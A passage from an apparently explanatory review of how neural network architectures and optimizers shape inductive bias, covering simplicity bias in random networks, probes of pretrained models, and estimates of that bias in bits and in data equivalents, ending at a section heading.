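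That search used random mutations, but gradient descent also moved away from the perfect solutions in the three tasks where Abudy and colleagues could apply it. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) found that a correct LSTM solution was not an optimum of the usual objectives, even with early stopping or dropout, but was an optimum when the objective was description length. The exact bit counts depend on the code used to describe the networks, which in the parentheses task writes each weight as a fraction. A different code might give the larger network a shorter description.

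Networks also respond to properties that hardly affect the length of a rule. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) gave networks two features and multiplied one of them by a constant, which takes only a few bits to describe. When the less predictive feature (85% accurate, against 90% for the other) was 64 times larger, fully connected networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more strongly. Networks without nonlinear units showed little of this bias.

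These results can be reconciled with those of Marty and colleagues if each learner has its own code, in which a rule is short when that learner finds it easily. Yang and colleagues make this idea more precise by proving that, under certain conditions, the prequential regret is on average at least as large as a description length of the trained weights. The code for the weights comes from the training procedure, so weights have a short description if training often produces them. The interpretation fails for networks that barely fit their data. Three such networks had negative regret, and a description length cannot be negative.

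Even with its own code, an optimal compressor would choose the same rule every time it was given the same data, except near a tie. But in the grammar experiments, networks trained from different seeds could learn different rules, and a network could change rules during training on a fixed dataset. Marty and colleagues averaged three runs for most training-set sizes and ten for the smallest, so their gradual curves may hide such differences between runs.

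### A preference at one data size

When two rules fit the data unequally, a claim that a learner prefers one of them needs to include the size of the training set. In the watermark experiment, the same learner relied on shape at one training set size and on the watermark at another, so neither result describes its bias in general.

If a learner behaves like a compressor, multiplying the training set size at which it switches rules by the difference in loss per example gives the difference in bits needed to encode the two rules. In the calculation at the start, this is 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 bits. For an architecture that switched at 5,000 examples on the same data, the difference would be 1,000 bits. With 3,000 training examples, the two architectures would prefer opposite rules, but with 500 or 10,000 they would prefer the same one. Measuring at several sizes distinguishes a rule that an architecture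 never adopts from one that it adopts later.

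## How can a preference be found without guessing the rules first?

A test with two candidate rules can miss a third rule that nobody listed, as happened with the stars and moons and with the transformers that combined in-weights and in-context information. A longer list helps, but it can still leave out a rule. Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham (2023) point out in *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits* that a set of hand-made tests can lead to a wrong conclusion because it is incomplete.

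Some researchers sample networks with random weights and record which functions they compute. Others search for functions that a learner picks up from few examples, or fit a trained model to many small invented tasks and study how it extrapolates. These methods don't need a list of rules, but they still depend on choices such as a measure of simplicity or a set of inputs.

### Counting the functions of random networks

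Many different weight settings can compute the same function. A learner that picked its weights at random would most often end up with the functions that the most settings compute.

A single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is small enough to check by hand. Each input is 0 or 1, and the unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Suppose w₁ and w₂ can each be −1, 0 or 1, and b can be −½ or ½. That gives 18 settings, and there are 16 possible functions of two such inputs. The table shows five of them.

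| Function | Settings | Frequency | Prior in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 4 | 22% | 2.17 |
| Always 1 | 4 | 22% | 2.17 |
| x₁ | 1 | 5.6% | 4.17 |
| x₁ or x₂ | 1 | 5.6% | 4.17 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0% | – |

As with code lengths, the number of bits is −log₂ of the probability. If all 16 functions were equally likely, each would take 4 bits.

Now suppose the training data say that the output is 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1). Six of the 18 settings fit: four compute "always 0", one computes x₁, and one computes "x₁ and not x₂". For any function f that fits the training data S, Bayes' rule gives

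P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

Here P(S) is 6/18, so "always 0" has a probability of 2/3 and the other two have 1/6 each. The data rule out some functions but don't change the ratios between those that remain. "Always 0" is still four times as likely as x₁, a preference of 2 bits.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this count for a larger network in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. The network had seven yes/no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. Seven inputs allow 128 different input strings and 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to

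P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (88.7 r)

On this curve, the most common function had a probability of about 1.1%, or a prior of 6.5 bits, compared with 128 bits if all functions were equally likely. The common functions were all simple, meaning that their lists of 128 outputs compressed well. Drawing the weights from a different distribution hardly changed the curve.

If the curve continues to the rarest function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because a sample of ten billion can't measure probabilities much below one in ten billion (about 33 bits).

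### Measuring complexity instead of counting

With 20 yes/no inputs there are over a million input strings, and counting individual functions becomes impractical. Researchers instead measure some property of each random function, so they have to choose which property to measure, a choice that counting avoids.

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) measures sensitivity, the probability that flipping one random bit of a random input changes the output. A constant function has a sensitivity of 0, PARITY has 1, and a typical random function has about ½. With every weight drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers had much lower sensitivity than LSTMs. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners use, both architectures had low sensitivity and the difference shrank, so its size depends on how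 the weights are drawn.

The difference also appeared after training. When the researchers trained both architectures on random labels until they made no errors, the transformers ended with less sensitive functions. In another test, the correct label depended on only a few bits of the input, and the training labels contained 10% noise. Transformers generalized almost perfectly, while LSTMs fitted the noise. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that when the noise is in the inputs instead of the labels, LSTMs generally fail and transformers learn only some functions. It argues that the same preference for low sensitivity keeps transformers from learning the others.

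Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) asked which parts of an architecture produce such a preference. For *Neural Redshift*, they gave networks random weights, evaluated each one on a regular grid of inputs, and broke the resulting pattern down into waves. Their main measure was the average frequency,

C = Σₖ k·aₖ / Σₖ aₖ

where aₖ is the strength of the wave with frequency k. A smooth function has a low C. Two other measures, based on polynomials and on compression, gave closely related results.

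Almost every random network with ReLU units computed a simple function, whatever its depth or the size of its weights. When tanh or sine replaced ReLU, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity, as did layer normalization, which rescales the values inside the network. Multiplying internal values with each other, as attention does, raised complexity. Width had no effect. The simplicity bias therefore comes from particular components, not from neural networks in general. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the bias helps on average but not on every task.

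Goldblum and colleagues had noted that untrained language models prefer simple sequences, and this preference seems to come from the same components. Teney and colleagues generated sequences of 100 tokens (the units of text the model processes) from untrained GPT-2 networks. Replacing the usual activation function with ReLU made the sequences more repetitive, while tanh or sine made them less repetitive.

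The complexity measures leave out a lot. Networks with different activation functions produced visibly different patterns even when their complexity was similar. On a task that required a complex function, some architectures failed even after the researchers tuned their complexity to match the task.

### Do trained networks follow the random prior?

Practitioners train networks with gradients rather than by drawing random weights until one setting fits the data. The random prior is therefore informative about trained networks only if gradient training favours the same functions.

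The most detailed evidence that it does comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard optimizer, adjusts a network's weights after each small batch of examples. The researchers trained a fully connected network a million times on 10,000 images to tell even digits from odd ones. They treated each trained network's answers on 100 test images as its function, which allows about 10³⁰ possible functions. They then drew a million functions from an approximation of the random prior, restricted to functions that fit the training data.

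Both methods found the same 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random sample. For the most common functions, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. Agreement was similar but looser for convolutional networks and LSTMs.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Errors on different test images were roughly independent, so much of it may only mean that the same images are hard for both methods. The test images also resembled the training images, and the experiment didn't include inputs on which two plausible rules disagree. The approximation of the random prior is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

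In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) avoided the approximation by drawing random weights until a network classified every training image correctly. A random function would fit 16 two-class labels once in 65,536 attempts on average, and each further image doubles that number, so the method works only for tiny training sets. With 16 images of zeros and sevens, the random convolutional networks classified about 83% of new images correctly, while those trained by SGD reached 96.3%.

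An earlier study had found no such gap. Peleg and Hein traced the difference to that study's large starting weights, which made the loss tiny as soon as the networks fitted the labels, so training almost stopped. With those starting weights, Peleg and Hein's own SGD networks also scored only 83.6%.

The same comparison was used to separate the effects of architecture and optimizer. Making the networks wider improved those trained by SGD but not the random ones, so that benefit comes from the optimizer. Making them deeper hurt both kinds about equally, which suggests that the architecture causes the harm.

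The size of the training set may explain the conflicting results. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1. Their algorithm flips a few weights at a time and tends to avoid combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often, so it can estimate how many weight settings produce even very rare combinations. They compared training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, and the advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the set grew.

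That fits the earlier studies, one of which found close agreement with 10,000 images while the other found a large gap with 16. However, more data leave any two learners less room to disagree, so the shrinking gap doesn't prove that the random prior drives the result. The gap is also largest with few examples, when an inductive bias matters most.

### Inventing labels that a learner finds easy

Dorrell and colleagues search for easy functions directly, using a second network, called the meta-learner, that makes up the task:

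1. The meta-learner assigns a label to every input in a dataset.
2. The learner under study starts from fresh weights and trains on about 30 of these labelled inputs.
3. The experimenter measures the learner's error on the remaining inputs.
4. The meta-learner adjusts its weights to reduce that error, and the cycle repeats.

The easiest task would be to give every input the same label, so a penalty also pushes the meta-learner to spread its labels evenly between −1 and 1. To find more than one function, the researchers train additional meta-learners, each with a penalty for labels that correlate with those of earlier ones.

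The method was tested on learners whose preferences can be derived mathematically. For a linear learner given points on a circle, it found linear labels. For a learner that fits a linear function to fixed random features of points on a sphere, theory predicts a particular series of smooth waves. The first three functions the method found matched this prediction to 96%, and the next three to 91%.

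The same tool can compare two learners by rewarding the meta-learner when one generalizes well and the other badly. This would suit comparisons between architectures, but Dorrell and colleagues found it hard to make the method reliable when the learners are similar.

The best demonstration of the meta-learner's value uses a model of the circuit that fruit flies use to judge odours. A neuron in this circuit that receives one input from a group tends to receive others from the same group. An earlier study with hand-made tasks had concluded that this wiring makes the circuit treat inputs in a group alike. The meta-learner found that preference only when all the connections from the inputs were also positive. Otherwise, the easiest function to learn could still treat two inputs from the same group differently.

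Functions that a network learns easily are less informative when nobody can describe them. With images of zeros and ones, the meta-learner rediscovered the division between the two digits, and its labels matched them for 99% of the images. If it had divided the images in an unfamiliar way, the researchers would have had to work out what the division meant.

### Directions that image classifiers prefer

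Limiting the search to directions in the space of pixel values gives a more systematic answer. Any small change to an image, such as "slightly brighter on the left" or "faint vertical stripes", is one of these directions. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) looked for the directions along which a network most readily separates two classes.

They began with artificial images of the form

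x = εyv + noise

where y is the class (−1 or 1), v is the direction that carries it, and ε sets the strength of the signal. The noise has no component along v, so a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly, and simple logistic regression can find it. Large convolutional networks fitted nearly all 10,000 training images for every direction, but for many directions they failed on new ones. When the researchers removed the pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values, the networks did about equally well in the directions tested.

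Training a network for every possible direction would take far too long, but the preferences can be estimated without training. The method computes the gradient ∇f, which measures how strongly each pixel affects the output, for many random weight settings and averages the matrix ∇f∇fᵀ. The eigenvectors of this average are the preferred directions, ranked by their eigenvalues. Networks trained on the artificial images did steadily worse as the signal moved down this ranking, which confirmed the estimate.

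The order also mattered for real photographs. The researchers hid a faint code for the correct class in every CIFAR-10 training image. Networks relied on the code and did badly on clean test images when it lay along one of the first directions, but mostly ignored it and generalized almost normally when it lay along one of the last. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the content of the first directions with that of the last. Although the swap lost no information and the networks still fitted the training images, their test accuracy fell substantially.

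Each architecture had its own list, and the lists did not simply run from coarse patterns to fine ones. An experimenter who assumed that networks always prefer low frequencies would have missed this. The method finds only preferences between directions, so it can't reveal a preference for a rule such as "count the objects". The study covered convolutional networks, and transformers were left to later work.

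### Reading assumptions from many small tasks

A pretrained model may carry assumptions from its first task into new ones. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an inductive bias probe to test for these assumptions. The researcher specifies which facts about an input should matter, called its state, but doesn't have to specify a rule.

In their simplest example, a marker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and a sequence lists its moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so they have the same state. The researchers pretrained models to predict the next move. They then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned each model on 100 labelled sequences, and recorded its answers for new sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of random labels.

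The probe measures whether sequences with the same state get the same answer, and whether sequences with different states get different answers across the datasets. It doesn't measure accuracy, because no single answer is correct for a position that the examples don't cover. Both scores are needed, because a model that always answers 0 does perfectly on the first and fails the second. On the scale in the table, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Othello is a board game in which the state is the position of all the pieces. Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer architectures that carry an internal state from step to step, as recurrent networks do.

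| Pretrained model | Line: same state | Line: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All five models almost always predicted legal moves, but none consistently used the state in new tasks. The results don't support a general ranking of the architectures, because the transformer did worst on the line but not on Othello, and the recurrent networks had fewer layers than the transformer. The scores also depend on the number of fine-tuning examples. The transformer's score for different Othello boards was 0.36 with 10 examples, 0.62 with 100 and 0.85 with 500.

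The models seemed to group Othello boards by which moves were legal next. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on other pairs. Legal moves are all the information a model needs to make legal predictions, so distinguishing boards with the same legal moves would have helped it little in pretraining.

### Planets without Newton's law

In the best-known use of the probe, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the state, which under Newton's laws consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for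 similar ones.

They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force of gravity and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance. A simple method given the true state recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the data were sufficient.

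One objection is that a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the model couldn't infer that mass from positions. The force experiment partly addressed this by giving the model two known forces from each test orbit. Pretraining on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses are easier to infer from the motion, also led to a wrong formula. Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also failed to recover the law when given 10 of the 450 force values for each orbit. That test was small, and the prompt did not identify the values as forces.

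*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the result depends on how many earlier positions a transformer can use. With a long context, transformers fitted an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continued the curve, as Kepler described orbits. With a short context, they computed forces from the latest positions, as in Newton's mechanics. So the first model's failure doesn't show that transformers in general can't acquire a bias towards Newton's laws.

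### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ in what the researcher has to choose, in the cost and in how easy the result is to understand.

| Method | Choice in advance | Main cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting random functions | Inputs and distribution of weights | Up to billions of samples, even for seven inputs | A probability for each function, easy to read |
| Scoring random functions | The same, and a measure of complexity | Low, with no training | One number, which hides the kind of function |
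| Inventing labels | Inputs | Retraining the learner at every step | A few functions, hard to describe for images |
| Preferred directions | None beyond the kind of preference | Gradients of untrained networks | An ordered list of image patterns |
| Inductive bias probe | A state | Pretraining, then about 100 fine-tuning runs | Two scores or a curve for that state |

Testing a network with random weights reveals the least about a large pretrained model, because it leaves out everything the model learned. The probe's results reflect what the model learned, so they can't isolate the architecture's contribution unless the experimenter also varies the architecture while keeping the pretraining data fixed, as in the Othello comparison. Inventing labels is the most open-ended search, but its published tests used small learners. Experimenters can use a function found this way as a candidate rule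 in an experiment with ambiguous data.

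## How many bits of information does an architecture supply?

Finding a function that a network prefers does not show how much the preference helps on a real task. The measure in bits that Boopathy and colleagues proposed in 2023, called inductive bias complexity, puts a number on this help:

I = −log₂ P(test error ≤ ε | the hypothesis fits the training data)

A hypothesis is a function drawn at random from a hypothesis space, a set of functions with a probability for each. If a hypothesis that fits the training data has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the target test error ε, the task needs 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the chance is 1 in 2, the task needs one bit. The bits measure only the information that the designer must supply beyond the training data, through the architecture, the optimizer or other settings.

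The measure has two forerunners. In 1988, David Haussler measured the strength of a bias by how much it restricts the hypotheses a learner can choose from. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposed rating a task's difficulty by how much information a learner needs beyond its training data.

### An upper bound

Functions that classify photographs well are too rare in a broad hypothesis space to find by random sampling, so the 2023 study calculates an upper bound on the number of bits. It represents each function as a sum of waves and uses the strengths of the waves as the function's coordinates. Under certain smoothness assumptions, any function that fits the training data and lies close enough to the true function must reach the target error. The calculation gives an upper bound because it ignores functions farther away that might also reach that error.

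The functions that fit the training data form a complicated region, which Boopathy and colleagues approximate by a disk with D dimensions and radius R. If the functions close enough to the true one fill a smaller disk of radius ρ, their share of the region is (ρ/R)ᴰ, and the bound is

I ≤ D · log₂(R/ρ)

If ρ is half of R, every dimension costs one bit, so a region with 1,000 dimensions gives a bound of 1,000 bits.

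D grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is the number of independent ways the inputs vary. If a grid divides each dimension into ten intervals, a function has to specify an output for every cell of the grid. Two dimensions give 100 cells. Boopathy and colleagues estimate 14 dimensions for MNIST, which would give 10¹⁴ cells, and 27 for CIFAR-10, which would give 10²⁷. Their bounds are about 10¹⁶ bits for MNIST and 3 × 10³² bits for CIFAR-10.

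Training data hardly lower these numbers. Each example removes only as many dimensions as there are classes, so the 60,000 digits of MNIST remove 600,000 dimensions out of trillions. By the study's rough estimate, learning ImageNet without a strong bias would take about 10¹⁵³ images. The target error also has little effect. Relaxing it from 0.1% to 1% on MNIST lowers the bound from 1.09 × 10¹⁶ to 0.90 × 10¹⁶ bits.

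Because of the exponential growth, combining two easy tasks can produce one that looks extremely hard. By this calculation, naming both digits in a pair of MNIST images takes about 10²⁶ bits, although a designer could simply classify each digit separately. Most of those bits are needed to narrow the hypothesis space to functions that do this, because the space gives them no extra weight.

### Estimating the bits from samples

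Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, replaced the bound with an estimate:

1. Draw functions from a hypothesis space, restricted to those that fit the training data.
2. Measure the mean squared error of each function on the test set.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the distribution of these errors.
4. Find the share of the curve that lies below the target error, and take −log₂ of it.

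They used two hypothesis spaces. For the neural network space, they trained a fully connected network 100 times, each time with a new random start and order of examples. The network had nine layers of 512 units, and each run made ten passes through the data. Unlike networks with random weights, these trained samples already reflect the optimizer's bias. For the kernel space, they drew 100,000 random functions that give similar outputs for nearby inputs. They stopped the fitting early to save computing time, so these functions may not match the training data exactly.

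The curve is a scaled non-central chi-squared distribution, which describes a sum of squared random numbers drawn from bell curves of equal width whose centres need not be zero. The test error is the sum of the squared differences between a function's outputs and the correct ones, and in the kernel space these differences follow bell curves. Their widths are unequal, which strictly calls for a more general distribution, but the simpler one has only three parameters to fit. For trained neural networks, the shape of the curve is an assumption, because this derivation does not cover them.

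The table gives the estimates in bits, next to the earlier upper bounds. The inverted pendulum task is to balance a pole. In Omniglot, a network is given one example of each of several unfamiliar handwritten characters and has to classify a new image. The earlier bounds for these two tasks apply to somewhat different versions of them.

| Task | Upper bound (2023) | Kernel space | Neural network space |
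|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot | 1.8 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

On MNIST, the neural network space needs about 2,530 fewer bits than the kernel space. Boopathy and colleagues conclude that choosing to use a neural network at all supplies much more bias than choosing between architectures.

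That conclusion depends on the choice of kernel. With this kernel, the correlation between a function's outputs for two images is e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the images. At a distance of 5, the correlation is about four in a million, and with pixel values between 0 and 1, most pairs of images are farther apart than that. A function's output for one image therefore gives almost no information about its output for most other images. This may be why MNIST and CIFAR-10 need nearly the same number of bits in this function space, although CIFAR-10 is much harder for every practical method. A wider kernel would be a stronger baseline and might reduce the advantage of neural networks.

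### How a model gets its bits

Both studies set the target ε to the test error that a trained model reached in earlier work. They credit the model's architecture with the number of bits needed to reach that error. The table shows some of the 2024 results in the neural network space. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and all the models except the fully connected ones are convolutional.

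| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlexNet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.5 |
| Deeply supervised network | 0.3 | 0.0 | 405.6 |
| MCDNN (several networks combined) | 7.7 | 0.0 | – |
| DenseNet | – | 7.2 | 507.1 |

It is odd that several convolutional networks score zero bits, because d'Ascoli and colleagues found that convolutional networks classify CIFAR-10 much better than fully connected ones. Boopathy and colleagues explain that a zero means random members of the hypothesis space outperform the model. This can hardly be true of accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the members of this space are themselves fully connected networks.

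A more likely cause is the way the study converts accuracy into squared error. The fitted curve describes mean squared error, but earlier work usually reports accuracy, so the study sets the squared error equal to 1 minus the accuracy. Suppose a network gives each of ten classes the value 0.1 for every input. Its squared error is 0.9² for the correct class and 0.1² for each of the other nine, which adds up to 0.9. Averaged over the ten outputs, as common software does by default, the error is 0.09. The conversion gives the same error to a model with 91% accuracy, so a convolutional network with 90% accuracy would look worse than the network whose output never changes.

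The conversion also affects the comparison between what a task needs and what a model supplies. CIFAR-10 needs 327.3 bits, but DenseNet, the best model in the table, supplies only 7.2. The 327.3 bits are for a target error of 1.0%, which is lower than DenseNet's error. Boopathy and colleagues took that target from their 2023 study. For MNIST the target was 0.1%. The number of bits rises steeply once the target falls below the errors of the sampled networks, so most of the 327 bits are needed to reduce the error from DenseNet's level to zero or nearly zero.

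The number of bits credited to an architecture is calculated from its test error, so it must rank models in the same order as test error does. The 2023 and 2024 studies therefore put the same five models in the same order on SVHN. But DenseNet gets 9% more bits than AlexNet by the 2023 formula and 7.5 times as many by the 2024 method. Converting test error to bits only changes the scale, and the choice of scale determines how large the differences between models look.

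Test error also depends on more than the architecture. Combining several networks, as MCDNN does, lowers the error without changing the architecture of any of them. The model with the most bits on CIFAR-10 in the 2023 study was a vision transformer that had first trained on a huge collection of other photographs, so part of the inductive bias attributed to it came from extra data. A fairer comparison would train each architecture on the same data with the same effort, but even then, ranking the architectures by bits would give the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

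### The same task in different hypothesis spaces

In the example with 19 numbers, where f(x) = x was the function to find, the number of bits the task needs depends on the hypothesis space, even though the data and the correct answer stay the same. The task needs about 68 bits if all functions are equally likely. If the space contains only polynomials up to x³, 19 functions fit the three examples, and the task needs 4.2 bits. If it contains only functions of the form ax + b, then f(x) = x is the only one that fits, and the task needs no bits.

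Boopathy and colleagues' bound for ImageNet is 3.55 × 10⁴¹ bits. In the same hypothesis space, the bound would be the same if the correct output were zero for every image, or if the correct labels came from a random function in the space. All functions in the space are equally likely, so a simple rule is as hard to single out as a complicated one. If they instead built a new space for the all-zero task by their usual method, it would contain a single function, and the task would need zero bits.

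The number of bits an architecture supplies depends on the hypothesis space it is compared with. A fully connected network supplies many bits relative to the kernel space and none relative to a space of similar fully connected networks. Boopathy and colleagues accept this dependence, and the 2024 definition makes the hypothesis space an explicit part of the measure. They point out that ImageNet would need fewer bits in a space of convolutional networks than in a space of neural networks in general. Two figures are comparable only if they come from the same hypothesis space, training data and target.

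### Probabilities too small to observe

A probability of 2⁻³²⁷ is roughly one in 10⁹⁸. With 100 sampled networks, the rarest outcome we can expect to see has a probability of about 1 in 100, or 6.6 bits. With 100,000 kernel functions, the limit is about 17 bits. Every estimate in the first table except the 1.0 bit for the pendulum is therefore an extrapolation from the fitted curve.

The CIFAR-10 estimate of 327.3 bits is extrapolated far beyond the sampled data. The last step of the calculation converts the fitted curve into a normal distribution, on which 327.3 bits corresponds to an error about 21 standard deviations better than the mean. A sample of 100 rarely extends beyond three standard deviations, and two curves that agree closely within that range can differ by hundreds of bits at 21.

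The final step also approximates the probability of being at least z standard deviations better than the centre of the curve as e^(−z²/2), which is inaccurate when z is near 0. At z = 0 it gives 1 instead of one half, so a model as good as the median sample gets zero bits when it should get one. Differences of about one bit between models are therefore meaningless.

Boopathy and colleagues prove a limit on the error of their estimate. With probability 1 − σ,

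|estimate − true value| ≤ ξₕ + ξₗ + (κ/n) · √(r · log(2r/σ))

Here ξₕ measures how far the sampled functions differ from the intended hypothesis space, and ξₗ measures how far the true distribution of test errors differs from the best curve of the chosen type. The last term accounts for the randomness of drawing only n functions. It also contains r, the number of averages needed to determine the curve, and an unspecified constant κ.

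The term ξₗ is the largest difference between the logarithms of the two distributions at any error, including errors far from any sample. Boopathy and colleagues set it to zero if the test errors follow a scaled non-central chi-squared distribution exactly. The limit is then small, but only because they assume that the extrapolation is correct.

Other assumptions are also doubtful. The theorem requires a curve that covers a limited range of errors, but a chi-squared distribution has no upper limit. It also assumes that the curve is fitted by matching averages, but the researchers used maximum likelihood. The last term is too optimistic, because the gap between the average of n independent samples and its true value normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, not 1/n. With 100 networks, the factor would be 1/10 instead of 1/100.

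### Measuring volume in weight space

Some recent methods measure how much of weight space leads to a given behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from one trained network. They move its weights in a random direction until its output probabilities differ from the original by 0.01 nats on average, and record the distance. Repeating this in many directions gives the size of the region in which the network behaves almost the same. Weighting this region by the distribution of initial weights gives the probability that a random initialization would land in it, and −log₂ of that probability is again a number of bits.

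For a Pythia language model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 commonly used to store one. Either the volume estimate is still much too small, or training moved the weights to values that were very unlikely at initialization.

Sampling random directions is likely to underestimate the volume, because the sample will almost certainly miss the directions that matter most. With N weights, each direction contributes in proportion to rᴺ, where r is how far the region extends in that direction. If N is a million, a direction in which the region extends 1% farther counts about 10⁴³²¹ times as much. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by using information the optimizer has already stored to identify the weights that affect the loss least, then sampling more often in those directions.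 This raised their estimates considerably, but they say it is still unclear how close the results are to the true volume.

Scherlis and Belrose's comparisons of similar networks are more informative than their absolute figures. They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 normally and another with an added objective that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training images, but the second generalized worse, and by the end of training its region of weight space was smaller. This fits the idea that solutions that generalize well take up more of weight space. They did not compare different architectures trained to behave alike, which measuring an architecture's contribution would require.

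The method of Pakman and colleagues comes closer to the 2024 definition. It counts weight settings by both training and test accuracy, so it could supply the required probability without a fitted tail. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with a similar algorithm, counted settings only by their training loss, which does not measure generalization.

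In the smallest of Pakman and colleagues' three networks, a typical random setting of the weights that fits all 600 MNIST training images classifies 75.0% of test images correctly, compared with 88.5% after gradient descent. The number of bits needed to get from 75.0% to 88.5% would directly measure what gradient descent adds to the architecture. The published curves cover only ten percentage points of test accuracy, which is too narrow a range to calculate that number. Extending them would take a lot of computing time, since some runs took more than three weeks even though the networks had at most about 152,000 weights.

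Another study suggests that the number of bits a task needs beyond what the architecture and the data provide can be very small. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, studied networks with ordinary weights by applying a method that physicists use to simulate molecules. In the version published in 2026, they report that typical weight settings with low training loss generally did better on test data than networks trained by standard methods. If more than half of the settings that fit the data reach the target, the task needs less than one additional bit. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one case it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

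Even an accurate number of bits would not identify the bias. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to find a formula for it instead. They assume that a trained network has minimized its loss plus a hidden penalty R, so that at the final weights the two gradients cancel:

−∇L = ∇R

The researcher proposes a type of penalty, such as λ times the sum of the squared weights, and solves for λ. The method recovered penalties that Rudoler and colleagues had deliberately added. It did less well with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Networks trained on MNIST with dropout had a median test accuracy of 98.35%, compared with 97.86% without it. When the team replaced dropout with its estimated penalty, accuracy was 97.85%, so the penalty reproduced none of the benefit. The method also needs a version of the network without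 the feature under study, which exists for dropout but not for an architecture as a whole.

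## How much training data is an architectural bias worth?

Measuring the data equivalent requires a second learner for comparison but, unlike a measurement in bits, no hypothesis space. The researcher plots each learner's test error against the number of training examples, picks an error that both can reach, and reads off how many examples each one needs. The data equivalent is the horizontal gap between the two curves at that error.

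Test error often falls as a power of the number of examples. Suppose it is a·n^−α after n examples with the bias, and b·m^−β after m examples without it. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

m = (b/a)^(1/β) · n^(α/β)

Suppose a learner with the bias has an error of a/√n after n training examples, and a learner without it has an error of b/√m after m examples. If b is twice a, the second learner needs four times as many examples to reach the same error, so m = 4n. With a = 1, the first learner has an error of 1% after 10,000 examples. The second has an error of 2% at that point and needs 40,000 examples to reach 1%. The bias is worth a factor of 4 in data at every training set size.

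If the exponents differ, the factor changes as the data grow. The table shows how many examples the learner without the bias needs in three made-up cases.

| Examples with the bias | α = β = 0.5, b/a = 2 | α = 0.5, β = 0.25, b/a = 1 | α = 0.25, β = 0.5, b/a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 100 million | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 4 million | 1 trillion | 100,000 |

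In the last column, the bias reduces the amount of data needed below 10,000 examples, makes no difference at 10,000, and increases the amount needed above that. Many researchers expect architectural biases to follow this pattern.

### A proof for convolution

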